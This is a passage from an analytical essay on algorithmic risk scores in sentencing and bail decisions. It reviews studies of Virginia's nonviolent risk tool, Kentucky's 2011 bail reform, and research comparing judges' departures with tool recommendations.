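Incarcerating the people most likely to commit crimes should reduce crime, even if the number incarcerated stays the same. The 2019 draft instead found that felony reconvictions within three years rose by one percentage point, a small but statistically significant increase. In the 2023 appendix, the estimate is 0.8 points and no longer significant. The tool had no measurable benefit for public safety, and the evidence that it did harm is weak.

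One possible reason is that jail makes people more likely to offend later, which would cancel the benefit of holding them. The cutoff can be used to test this because people just above it went to jail more often than people just below it, for reasons unrelated to their character. Stevenson and Doleac found that the group just above was about 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years, and about 6 points less likely within seven. Incarceration seems to have prevented some crime, at least for people near the cutoff.

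The score's weak predictive power is a more likely explanation. Its AUC is 0.579, well below the 0.64 to 0.73 that Desmarais and colleagues found for pretrial tools. Stevenson and Doleac expect this is because it covers a narrow group of low-level offenders, whose risks are hard to tell apart. They built their own machine-learning model with many more inputs, including race, and its AUC was only 0.591. Because the two figures are so close, they conclude that Virginia's tool "appears sound". The tool is about as accurate as this data allows, but a judge who has already read the defendant's record may not learn much from it.

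The jump in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, and for most of the following decade Stevenson and Doleac could not distinguish it from zero. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges diverted also fell, from 45–50 percent in the early years to 35–40 percent by 2017. Training and novelty may have raised the early figures. Judges may also have tried the tool and found that it didn't help.

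### Youth, sympathy and race

Among defendants with the same score and the same guideline sentence, those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to be diverted than older ones. This was true whether or not the box was checked. Overall, judges diverted 44 percent of defendants when it was checked and 16 percent when it wasn't. In the 2023 appendix, which also compares defendants before the same judge, the younger defendants' sentences were about 23 percent shorter.

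A 21-year-old gets 13 points just for his age, so a 40-year-old with the same score must have earned those points some other way, often through a longer record. Judges might simply be punishing the record. Controlling for the guideline sentence, which reflects both the offense and past convictions, should deal with most of this problem, though perhaps not all.

Judges might also have known something about risk that the tool missed. In the draft, Stevenson and Doleac tested this with a separate prediction built from a wider set of court data, and found that this prediction did not help explain which defendants judges chose to divert. The test can't rule out private knowledge, because court data doesn't record everything a judge sees in the courtroom, such as a convincing employer or a worried mother. But the departures look more like sympathy than better forecasting, because judges were also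 more lenient toward women and, in some comparisons, toward unemployed people.

The tool still made judges somewhat harsher toward young defendants. After 2002, the incarceration rate for eligible defendants under 23 rose by about 4 percentage points relative to the rate for older ones.

Judges did not show Black defendants equal sympathy. In the appendix estimates, Black defendants' sentences were roughly 12 percent longer when the score, guideline sentence and judge were the same. The score also contributed to disparity. Race is not an input, but in the draft, white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be classified as low risk than Black defendants with the same guideline sentence. Past incarceration, employment, gender and marital status contributed most to the racial gap in scores.

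The risk score had no detectable effect on racial disparities in sentencing across the state. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges were already sentencing Black defendants more harshly, so a tool that also favored harsher sentences for them added little. Their estimates are too imprecise to exclude a relative increase of up to 12 percent in the length of Black defendants' sentences.

Racial disparities widened more among judges who seemed to rely most on the risk score, meaning those whose decisions changed by more than the median at the score cutoff. In this group, incarceration of Black defendants rose by about 4 percentage points relative to white defendants, and their sentences grew about 17 percent longer. The incarceration estimate is only borderline statistically significant, and the change at the cutoff is a noisy measure of how much an individual judge used the tool. Stevenson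 and Doleac call the result a red flag and do not generalize from it. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that closer attention to a score makes sentencing fairer.

### If every judge had obeyed the box

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had strictly followed the recommendations. Because "alternative punishment" can mean probation or a shorter jail term, and an empty box isn't a recommendation, they tried four rules in the 2023 appendix. The gaps in the table are percentage-point differences in the share of defendants incarcerated.

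| Rule | Change in share incarcerated | Change in gap between under-23s and older defendants | Change in gap between Black and other defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody with a low score goes to prison or jail | −19.3 | +12.1 | +3.4 |
| Low scorers avoid custody if they faced jail, and get 12 months in jail if they faced prison | −7.3 | +7.6 | −0.2 |
| Low scorers avoid custody if they faced jail, and get 12 months in jail if they faced prison; high scorers get the average sentence for their score and guideline sentence | +4.7 | +11.4 | −2.3 |
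| Nobody with a low score goes to prison or jail; high scorers get the average sentence for their score and guideline sentence | −7.3 | +15.8 | +1.2 |
| **What judges actually did** | +1.0 (not significant) | about +4 | no detectable change |

If judges had strictly followed the first rule, the results would have been much closer to what the legislature wanted than they actually were. The one rule that increases incarceration may do so because it assigns everyone in a group the group's average sentence. If half of a group gets probation and half gets a year, the average is six months, so the simulation counts everyone in the group as incarcerated.

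Every rule widens the gap between young and old defendants, but the gap can widen without the young being treated more harshly. Under the first rule, incarceration would fall so much overall that young defendants would probably also go to jail less often than before, though the drop would be smaller than for older defendants. Young defendants are more clearly worse off under the rules that also remove the leniency judges show to young people with high scores. The changes by race are small, and none is clearly different from zero.

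The simulations estimate sentences but not reoffending, which Stevenson and Doleac considered too speculative to estimate under strict adherence because of the selective labels problem. Their work therefore can't show whether following the tool's recommendations would have made Virginia safer. The simulations also assume that prosecutors would have brought the same charges and offered the same pleas. If diversion had been automatic, some prosecutors would surely have looked for charges that the tool doesn't cover.

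### Judges' habits and empty treatment places

In a statewide survey by Monahan and colleagues, cited by Stevenson and Doleac, only half of Virginia's judges said they "always" or "almost always" consider the nonviolent risk result. Thirty-eight percent said they rely mainly on judicial experience. One judge told Garrett and Monahan, "I also don't go to psychics", when explaining his view of the tool.

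Because judges' attitudes vary this much, the outcome depends heavily on which judge imposes the sentence. According to the 2018 brief, the strictest judges diverted about 20 percent of the people recommended for diversion, the median judge about 40 percent, and the most lenient almost 70 percent.

Some of this variation comes from which programs are available locally, not from what judges think of the score. Research by Garrett and colleagues, also cited by Stevenson and Doleac, suggests that judges divert more low-risk defendants in counties that offer some alternative, such as mental health treatment. *Risk and Resources*, a study based on 24 interviews in Virginia, also found that the availability of local programs influences whether judges use the score. In 2018 the Associated Press reported on University of Virginia research which found that thousands of low-risk people had not been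 diverted. Garrett said many were missing out on alternatives such as substance abuse treatment.

A lack of places to send defendants only partly explains the low diversion rates, since rates were also low in many of the state's most populous counties. But the data count a departure both when a judge distrusts the tool, as the one who compared it to a psychic did, and when a judge wants to follow the recommendation but has nowhere to send the defendant.

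### The same score for a richer and a poorer defendant

Skeem, Scurich and Monahan ran an experiment on 340 judges that came closer than court records can to showing how one judge would treat the same defendant with and without a risk score. The abstract appears in Palo Alto University's *The Role of Risk Assessment Instruments and Algorithms in Criminal Justice Decision-Making*. Each judge read one of four versions of a case and chose probation, jail or prison. The versions differed only in whether the defendant was relatively affluent or relatively poor, and in whether they included risk assessment information.

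The risk information made judges less likely to incarcerate the affluent defendant and more likely to incarcerate the poor one. The information was the same in both cases, so judges must have interpreted it differently depending on the defendant. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that it may have triggered negative stereotypes about poor people. Alternatively, judges who had seen poverty as a reason for mercy may have begun to see it as a sign of danger when the file included risk information.

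The judges decided on paper, with no lawyers and nobody's freedom at stake, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a real courtroom. Still, the experiment shows that a judge can interpret the same score differently for two people and treat them unequally, which an audit of the tool alone would miss.

### Rejecting a correct prediction

Youth is the clearest example of why a sentencing judge may accept a prediction and still decide against it. Young people reoffend more often, so their age raises the score. Many judges and legislatures also regard the young as impulsive, easily led and still developing, and therefore less to blame. Youth is thus a reason for prison if the aim is to prevent crime, even though it makes prison less deserved.

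*Assessing Risk*, an article in *Judicature*, describes Norval Morris's theory of limiting retributivism, the most influential attempt to combine these aims. Under this theory, what a person deserves sets an upper limit on punishment, and within the range of "not undeserved" sentences a judge may consider practical matters such as the risk of reoffending. A low score could therefore justify giving an older thief less than the maximum, but a high score could never justify giving a 20-year-old more than his crime deserves. Virginia's nonviolent tool fits the theory fairly well, since its only formal effect is to permit a lighter sentence. The sex offense tool fits less easily, because a sentence at the top of a range raised by 300 percent is consistent with the theory only if the offender deserved that sentence regardless of his score.

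Research that treats every new offense as a judge's failed prediction can exaggerate how much a tool could improve on judges. Suppose a judge gives probation to a 20-year-old with a high risk score, and he steals again within a year. The judge may have expected the theft and still thought that a year in jail was too much for someone that age. If so, the theft doesn't prove the judge wrong.

The argument doesn't justify longer sentences for Black defendants than for others with the same score, because no accepted aim of punishment calls for them. It is also weaker at bail, where judges may well want to spare the young from jail too, but the legal test is mostly about risk. Stevenson and Doleac inferred the judges' motives from patterns in thousands of sentences, not from anything the judges wrote. A Virginia judge who ignores a checked box and stays within the ordinary range doesn't have to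 explain why, so a defendant's file will not show whether the judge doubted the prediction, accepted it but gave other considerations more weight, or never looked at the box.

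## Do recommendations give judges cover?

A bail judge's mistakes are usually visible only when the judge was lenient. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the case of Keith White, who faced drug, gun and traffic charges in Kentucky. In August 2018 a district judge set his bail at $7,500. White could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Nobody can find out whether he would have come to court if released, but if he had been released and hurt someone, people would have known which judge made the decision.

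Twenty-nine states, including Kentucky, elect their trial judges. Stevenson and Doleac cite a common belief that voters punish a judge for releasing someone who then commits a crime, but that they may not notice when a judge jails someone harmless. The judges Esthappan interviewed described the same fear.

A judge who follows a recommendation to release someone might be able to shift some of this blame to whoever wrote it. That would be a reason to follow the recommendation even if the judge learned nothing about the defendant from it. Kentucky offers the best test of this idea, because in 2011 its legislature added a recommendation to a risk score that judges already had.

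### The Kentucky tool and the 2011 reform

Kentucky's state pretrial agency built its own tool, the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, and used it from 2006 until the PSA replaced it in July 2013. An officer interviewed the arrested person, answered twelve yes-or-no questions and added up the points. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) gives the weights in force from March 18, 2011.

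| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| No verified local address for the past twelve months | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 |
| Current charge is a Class A, B or C felony | 1 |
| New offense while another case is pending | 7 |
| Active warrant for failure to appear, or an earlier failure to appear on a felony or misdemeanor | 2 |
| Earlier failure to appear for a criminal traffic violation | 1 |
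| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 2 |
| Prior felony conviction | 1 |
| Prior violent crime conviction | 1 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| Prior conviction for felony escape | 3 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 |

Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. A woman with a pending case, a missed court date, a misdemeanor conviction and a history of drug abuse would score 13, which is moderate. If she also had no verified means of support, she would score 14, which is high.

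Within 24 hours of booking, the officer phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offense. The judge set bail within minutes. The defendant was not on the call, and no prosecutor had reviewed the charges. The officer could tell the judge the risk level but not the points that produced it.

House Bill 463 took effect on June 8, 2011. It recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for people at high risk. The scoring points and the three risk bands stayed the same. A judge could depart from the recommendation by giving the officer a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

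The recommendation was far more lenient than the judges had been. It covered the low and moderate bands, which held about 90 percent of cases, but before the reform judges had released people without money bail in only 32 percent of cases. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching existing practice would have covered only scores below 4. The legislature evidently wanted to change how judges treated risk, since it had done nothing to improve the prediction.

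### Beliefs or costs

According to Albright, such a recommendation could affect a judge by changing either what the judge believes about the defendant or the consequences the judge faces for a mistake. In her model, the judge chooses between money bail and "lenient bail", her term for release without a money requirement.

Let *p* be the chance that the defendant misses court or is arrested again after lenient bail, and *M* the cost to the judge if that happens. Let *q* be the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and *D* the cost to the judge of jailing someone. The judge sets money bail when

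*p* × *M* > *q* × *D*.

Misconduct after money bail costs the judge nothing in this model, because it makes the strict choice look right.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *q* is one half, *D* is 1 and *M* is 5. The judge then sets money bail for anyone whose chance of misconduct is above 10 percent. If a recommendation to release lowers *M* to 4, the threshold rises to 12.5 percent. Defendants between the two thresholds now go home without paying, even though the judge's estimate of their risk has not changed.

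The two theories predict different results in Kentucky. If a recommendation matters only because it reveals the risk level, adding one should have changed nothing, since judges already had the level. If it makes a visible mistake less damaging to the judge, lenient bail should have become more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants and stayed the same for high-risk ones.

### What changed in June 2011

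Albright analyzed about 131,000 first bail decisions that district judges made between March 2011 and June 2013. House Bill 463 also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offenses, so she excluded those offenses to keep the cases before and after the reform comparable.

Her first design, differences-in-differences, works like the statewide comparison in Virginia. It uses high-risk defendants as the comparison group because they got no new recommendation. Relative to them, the rate of lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31 percent, an increase of about half. The rate rose by 10 to 20 points at every score from 0 to 13. It did not rise similarly for high-risk defendants.

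The second design uses only defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac could compare defendants on either side of a cutoff directly. In Kentucky, the label changed along with the recommendation between scores of 13 and 14, and the share of people with a prior felony conviction rose from about 40 to 60 percent. Those differences in label and criminal history existed before the reform too, so Albright measured how much the gap in lenient bail between the two sides changed after it. She repeated this at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't.

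| Gap in lenient bail at the line | Before the reform | After the reform | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between moderate and high risk | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Between low and moderate risk | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points (not significant) |

Only 16 percent of people with a score of 14 received lenient bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40 percent.

Some of that increase may have come from the label. Before June 2011 officers and judges could leave the risk level out of the conversation, but the new law required them to discuss it. In the second row of the table, the label's effect before the reform is about 80 percent of its effect afterward (7.9 divided by 9.9), so judges had probably been using the level in about 80 percent of cases, and the label was new in the other 20 percent. Albright calculates that the label could account for at most 1.6 of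 the 6.2 points, which leaves 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation. Her main result, that the recommendation increased lenient bail by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, comes from this range.

The range is less certain than it looks because it doesn't account for uncertainty in the table's estimates, and those from before the reform are based on less than three months of data. It also depends on the assumption that judges had consulted the risk level equally often at both lines.

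Albright's other check avoids most of these assumptions. She looked at people arrested for misdemeanors who had a score of zero, meaning no missed court dates, no convictions and no pending case. A judge on the phone would know that such a person was low risk without being told the risk level. If the reform worked only by making judges consider the risk level, it should have had little effect on this group. But lenient bail rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from a base of 66 percent.

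### Is it really blame?

The Kentucky evidence is strong that the recommendation by itself changed decisions, but much weaker that it did so by shifting blame. The court records contain bail orders, but not what judges feared or whom voters held responsible. Albright infers the role of blame from the pattern of decisions and says only that her results are "consistent with" it. In McKay's article, Albright says that after the reform some of the blame "may go to the legislature".

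The same pattern could also arise if recommendations change what judges believe about risk. The three bands only rank defendants, so a judge who hears "moderate" doesn't learn how likely the person is to miss court. When the legislature recommends releasing people in that band, the judge might reasonably conclude that their risk is lower than the word suggests. Albright's model excludes this possibility by assuming that the recommendation reveals only the band.

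Judges may also have followed the recommendation because it was in a statute. Stevenson and Doleac describe release without money bail as the law's "presumptive default" for these defendants, and a judge who respects the legislature might comply without thinking about blame. Convenience may have contributed too, since judges had to give a reason only when they departed from the recommendation, though a two-word reason took little effort.

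The misdemeanor cases show why these explanations are hard to separate. They are the best evidence that judges' beliefs about risk did not change, because the judge already knew the defendant was low risk. But judges also had little need for cover in these cases, since a first-time misdemeanor defendant who misses court is unlikely to end a judge's career. Before the reform, judges still required money bail or ordered detention in about a third of them. Some of this may have been habit, which an instruction from the legislature could break without giving judges cover.

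Albright supports the blame theory with anecdotes. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal over low bail for a man who later committed a lethal crime, and critics said in part that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. In New York City, according to a news report she cites, judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. The Milwaukee case suggests that departing from a harsh assessment can increase blame. The New York judges were referring to a binding law, which gives better cover than a recommendation because it leaves the judge no choice to defend.

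She also cites earlier research on the influence of official advice. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) found that when officials miscalculated the range recommended by sentencing guidelines, the mistakes changed the sentences judges gave. Hausman (2024) found that US immigration authorities released half as many people after their tool stopped recommending release, although the tool's predictions changed at the same time. Neither result shows why officials followed the advice, and the judges given miscalculated ranges may simply have assumed the calculations were correct.

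### A large effect and a small one

The same reform is a standard example of a risk tool that had little effect. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose by 4 percentage points, from 63 to 67 percent. Stevenson and Doleac report that it would have risen by 37 points if Kentucky's judges had always followed the recommendation.

Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies arises because Albright counted bail orders that required no money, while Stevenson and Doleac counted people who got out of jail, including those who paid. If a judge requires no money from a defendant who would have paid $200 bail, Albright's count rises but the release rate stays the same. Albright's data also cover only the first bail decision, which a judge could change if the defendant had not paid within 24 hours.

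| | Albright | Stevenson and Doleac |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | First order requires no money | Release from jail before trial |
| Rate before the reform | 31% | 63% |
| Change after the reform | About 15 points | 4 points |
| Change if judges had always followed the recommendation | 69 points | 37 points |
| **Share of the possible change that happened** | About 22% | About 11% |

Together, the figures suggest that most of the extra lenient orders went to people who would have been released anyway. The orders still helped them, because they or their families kept the money they would have posted as bail. (Kentucky bans commercial bail bonds, so a defendant cannot pay a company to post bail.) But the orders did much less to reduce the jail population, which was the legislature's aim.

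The studies find similar effects when they measure the same outcome. The Intercept (2020) reports that Stevenson's 2018 study found a 13-point increase in people released without having to post bail in the months after the reform, with a larger effect for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Albright found a 15-point increase using a different group of cases, which excluded the minor offenses for which police were supposed to stop making arrests. Including those offenses could understate the reform's effect, because the people easiest to release would be missing from the later figures.

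Albright's "30 to 40 percent" can also sound larger than it is, because it is a relative increase from a very low base. For people near the top of the moderate band, the increase is about five or six more people in every hundred.

The rest of the difference is due to timing, since Albright's data end in June 2013, two years into the reform. According to The Intercept, more than half of the initial gain in release without bail had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, and Stevenson said judges were "going back to their prior ways". Stevenson and Doleac found that the overall release rate fell below its pre-reform level within a couple of years. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* puts the share of Kentucky cases subject to money bail at nearly 60 percent.

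This decline is hard to explain with the blame theory. The legislature had not withdrawn its recommendation, so judges could still have pointed to it after a release went wrong. Perhaps they found that the public blamed them anyway. The early increase may also have come from training and attention that faded, as may have happened in Virginia. The later figures are harder to interpret because Kentucky switched to a different tool, the PSA, in 2013.

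### Judges facing an election

If fear of blame makes judges follow recommendations, they should follow them more when they are about to face reelection. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) tested this in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, using judges who run in competitive partisan elections. Their data cover 38,953 bail hearings before 55 judges between November 2016 and July 2019. Seventeen of the judges were up for reelection in 2017, and the other 38 were the comparison group.

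The tool recommended detention in a fifth of the cases. Over the whole period, judges released 67 percent of the people it recommended detaining and 88 percent of those it recommended releasing. Angelova and colleagues found that just before the election, judges on the ballot became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal soon after it.

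All 55 judges had the tool, so the comparison measures the effect of an election and can't show what the recommendation added to it. Fear of blame is a natural explanation for the judges becoming stricter, because a judge who releases someone against a recommendation to detain has ignored a written warning, which an opponent could use in a campaign. But these judges might have become stricter without any recommendation. A nervous judge would jail high-risk defendants first anyway, because their records would look worst in a news story.

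Public attention also appears to make judges stricter between elections. Albright notes that *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that judges made harsher decisions after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime.

For a few months before the vote, judges on the ballot agreed with detention recommendations more often, probably for a reason unrelated to whether the recommendations were right. Angelova and colleagues found little change in pretrial misconduct from these stricter decisions and concluded that scrutiny through partisan elections will not make judges use risk scores more effectively. The change in decisions was brief and mainly affected a fifth of defendants, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

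### Whose decision is it?

Cover could give a judge more freedom. Suppose a judge thinks most moderate-risk defendants should go home but sets money bail because she could lose the next election over one bad release. A recommendation to release lets her do what she already thought was right. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that risk tools could in theory provide this kind of "political cover" to judges who prefer lenient sentences.

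The same recommendation could instead lead a judge who thought money bail was necessary to drop it because the legislature would share the blame. In that case, the legislature in effect made the decision and she ratified it.

Most Kentucky judges kept control of most decisions. The recommendation was to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, but the median judge did so only 37 percent of the time, according to Stevenson and Doleac. Some judges released more than 70 percent of these defendants this way, and others released almost none. If fear of blame was all that held the strict judges back, and the statute gave them cover, many more of them should have changed their practice. Either the statute gave them little cover or they sincerely preferred money bail.

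Still, the legislature decided which defendants judges had cover to release. If it had recommended release only for scores up to 10, the woman with 13 points would have had no recommendation in her favor. Albright estimates that the recommendation led to lenient bail for about one person in twenty near the cutoff, though the judges may have been glad to release all of them.

An experiment could test whether recommendations only free judges to order what they privately prefer or also lead them to order something else. Judges would confidentially record what they would order if nobody could blame them for the result, then issue their real orders, with a recommendation provided in randomly chosen cases. If recommendations only free judges, a recommendation to release should bring their real orders closer to their private choices and have no effect when they privately favored money bail. If it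 also changes their orders in those cases, the people who wrote the recommendation are making part of the decision. To test whether fear of blame explains the effect, researchers could check whether recommendations have less effect on judges who are about to retire than on judges who face a close election.

New Jersey, where the governor appoints judges, offers a rough comparison. Stevenson and Doleac point out that jail populations there fell sharply after a reform that included a risk tool, under two governors who supported it. The state changed much else in its bail law at the same time, so the drop can't be attributed to the judges' job security.

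Whether a recommendation protects judges from blame also depends on what it recommends. Kentucky's law recommended nothing for high-risk defendants, so it could make release safer for judges but gave them no new reason to fear it. Many local frameworks recommend cash bail or detention as well as release. If blame works as Albright suggests, a judge in one of those places who releases a high-scoring defendant risks more blame than she would with no tool.

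## Are judges' departures better than the recommendation?

In one large mid-Atlantic city, about 90 percent of bail judges did worse than the local risk tool would have done alone, and about 10 percent did better. In Dane County, the tool alone would have set more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioner did. The first study compares judges with the tool at the same release rate, while in the second, the tool can be stricter than the commissioner, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

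### Why nobody can simply count the mistakes

When a judge jails someone the tool would have released, nobody knows how that person would have behaved if released. This is the selective labels problem, and it leaves part of the tool's performance unknown.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a judge sees 1,000 low-scoring defendants and the tool recommends release for all of them. She releases 800, and 80 of those miss court or get arrested again, a misconduct rate of 10 percent. Releasing all 1,000 would have produced a rate of 8 percent if none of the 200 she jailed had gone on to miss court or get arrested, and 28 percent if all of them had. Her misconduct rate could therefore be much lower than the tool's or slightly higher, depending on what those 200 would have done.

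A second judge narrows this range if defendants are assigned to judges at random. Suppose a more lenient judge gets 1,000 similar defendants and releases 900, of whom 108 (12 percent) commit misconduct. Only 100 outcomes are now missing, so the tool's rate must lie between 10.8 and 20.8 percent, ignoring chance differences between the two groups. Researchers can also extrapolate. Misconduct rose from 10 to 12 percent as the release rate rose from 80 to 90 percent, which suggests about 14 percent if everyone were released. This estimate assumes that the trend continues, which is a safer assumption when some judges already release nearly everyone.

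Many courts rotate judges through shifts, so whether a defendant gets a strict or a lenient judge depends on who happens to be working. Economists call this quasi-random assignment, since courts rarely assign judges by actual lottery.

### Sixty-two judges in one city

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang used this method in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a 2023 working paper that appeared in a journal in 2025. They analyzed 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's own tool gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for anyone who scores 6 for new arrest, which is about 16 percent of cases.

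Judges departed from 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain, or 18 percent overall. They did take the tool into account, since the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switches from release to detention.

A judge may depart because she ranks defendants just as the tool does but draws the line in a different place. She may also disagree about who is risky, and only this kind of disagreement tests her predictions against the tool's. Angelova and her co-authors therefore compared each judge with what would have happened if the tool had released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores:

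difference = *M*(judge) − *M*(tool at the judge's release rate),

where *M* is the share of released people who miss court or get arrested again. If a judge releases 85 percent of defendants and 17 percent of them get into trouble, while the lowest-scoring 85 percent would have had a rate of 14 percent, the difference is 3 points. Leniency can't explain it, because both release the same number of people.

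On average, the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than under the tool's (standard error 0.5), an increase of about 15 percent. An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the tool, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. That estimate describes the group as a whole, because the figures for most individual judges are too noisy to show whether they did better or worse. Still, the differences between judges seem to last. A judge who looked one point worse than the tool in the first half of her cases was, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half.

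The result depends heavily on the quasi-random assignment. If the researchers had only assumed the best and then the worst about everyone in jail, they could have concluded only that between 0 and 98 percent of judges did worse than the tool. When they extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge at each score, and made the assumptions least favorable to their conclusion beyond that point, they still found that at least 87 percent of judges did worse.

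When Angelova, Dobbie and Yang weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated social cost, 91 percent of judges still did worse than the tool. The weighting matters because a judge might reasonably care more about a robbery than a missed hearing, though the city's law tells judges to consider only the risk of missed court and new crime. The judges who beat the tool on accuracy also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release among people who posed the same risk, so the weaker judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

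### Worse than a coin flip?

The study also estimates that 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. This estimate is much less certain. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 percent to nearly all.

The claim rests on an estimate that 14.7 percent of all defendants would commit misconduct if everyone were released, compared with 15.9 percent of those who actually were. Judges released 83 percent of defendants. For both figures to be right, the misconduct rate of the people kept in jail would have been only about 9 percent if they had been released, lower than that of the people judges did release. But an error of one percentage point in the 14.7 percent estimate would change the 9 percent figure by about six points, so the people in jail may well have been just as risky as those released, or riskier.

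Money bail may explain part of the judges' poor performance. Of the defendants who were released, 37 percent had to pay. The study counts defendants who can't pay as detained, so a low-risk person without savings may stay in jail while a high-risk person with savings goes home, even if the judge intended neither result. Setting bail without knowing what the defendant can afford is a bad decision, but it is a different mistake from misjudging who will miss court.

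### What the better judges used

To see what set the best judges apart, the researchers split the 62 into two groups. They called a judge "low-skill" if there was at least a 90 percent chance that she did worse than the tool, and "high-skill" otherwise. The "high-skill" label is generous, since it would include a judge with an 85 percent chance of doing worse. On average, though, the high-skill group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the tool's, and the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above it.

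The better judges and the others departed from the tool's recommendations at similar rates, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. Both groups were also much less likely to release a defendant who was already on probation or parole than another defendant with the same score.

The researchers then modeled each group's habits, using the tool's factors to predict whom the judges would release. The two models' decisions would have produced almost the same misconduct rates, slightly worse than the tool's. The better judges did better than their model, and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. Whatever else the judges considered seems to have helped the first group and hurt the second.

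Much of that extra information came from a written report by pretrial services, which judges usually used to decide before the hearing. Hearings lasted less than five minutes, and prosecutors almost never came. Besides the scores, the report listed the defendant's race, address and phone number, details of the charge, and any warnings from the pretrial officer. Compared with the better judges, the weaker judges were less willing to release people with no phone or an out-of-state address, though neither predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult or flagged by the officer as a threat, even though these facts did predict misconduct.

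In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and finances when deciding whether to require money bail, while the weaker ones said they gave more weight to demographic factors, especially race. This is suggestive at most, because the sample is small and people don't always know what influences them.

Some judges also released fewer defendants after hearing an unrelated serious case. When a judge heard the case of someone arrested for homicide, rape or another serious violent felony while out on bail, her release rate for other defendants fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts. She was usually not the judge who had released that person. The drop was 10 points for nonwhite defendants and less than one point for white defendants. Misconduct among the people she did release hardly changed, and her release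 rate was back to normal by the fourth shift. Only the weaker judges showed a clear reaction, although the difference between them and the other judges is on the edge of statistical significance.

The better judges may have succeeded partly because of the release conditions they set. At the same risk score, they ordered drug or alcohol conditions about 9 percentage points more often than the weaker judges, no-contact orders 7 points more often and supervision 13 points more often. The weaker judges set money bail about 10 points more often. If treatment and supervision keep some people out of trouble, the better judges improved the outcomes of the people they released without being any better at predicting who was dangerous. A court that wanted to learn from its best judges would need to separate the effect of these conditions from the effect of better prediction. The study's method can't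 do this, because it assumes that a released defendant would behave the same way whichever judge released him.

Judges in the better group would also be hard to identify by their backgrounds. Experience, political party, a law degree and time as a prosecutor made no detectable difference. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but with so few judges the true gap could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly twice as large.

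### Judges who follow release recommendations

RAND compared judges who often follow recommendations to release with judges who rarely do. The first group released more than three times as many defendants, yet recidivism was no different between the people assigned to each group. Racial disparities in detention were smaller where judges followed the tool more. RAND concludes that courts could release more people without harming public safety if the second group followed the tool more often.

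The recidivism comparison covers everyone assigned to a judge, including those who stayed in jail, so it largely avoids the selective labels problem. If the strict judges had prevented a lot of crime by detaining more people, their defendants as a group should have reoffended less.

The more similar the defendants the two groups of judges saw, the more confidently we can attribute the gap in release rates to the judges themselves. But the judges who follow the tool more often may simply be more lenient, so the comparison shows what to expect if a lenient judge replaces a strict one. RAND's conclusion also assumes that a strict judge who began to follow the tool would release the same sort of people as her lenient colleagues. That seems reasonable, since she would be releasing the people the tool recommends, but nobody has tested it by changing a strict judge's behavior.

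RAND found that judges often departed because they penalized criminal history and the severity of the charge more than the tool did. A judge's area, age and previous occupation also helped predict how often she followed the tool. Half of the variation between judges was unrelated to any characteristic the researchers observed.

### The New York benchmark

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues made the best-known case for algorithms over judges in an older paper, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They trained a machine-learning model on New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, using only information that judges had at the bail hearing. In their simulation, letting the model choose whom to jail could cut crime by up to about a quarter without jailing more people. The results were similar in national data. They also modeled the judges' decisions and concluded that a key problem was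 that judges tended to respond to "noise" as if it were signal, which fits how judges in the mid-Atlantic city reacted to unrelated crimes.

The simulation is a benchmark for prediction and leaves out much of what a bail judge does. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a summary for officials, explains that the model predicted failure to appear, the only legal basis for the release decision in the city's non-felony cases. So the "crime" in the headline figure is mainly missed court appearances. The researchers also left out the decisions about whether to set bail and how much. No judge saw the model's advice, so the result can't show how judges would have used it.

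Judges might also have good reasons that aren't in the data. A judge who jails a man with a low predicted risk may have learned something at the hearing, or may consider a missed court date in his case especially serious. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) developed a test to address this problem and applied it to about 758,000 New York City release decisions. The test classifies a judge as mistaken only if accurate predictions could not explain the judge's pattern of decisions, given some assumptions about what judges may care about and what else they may know.

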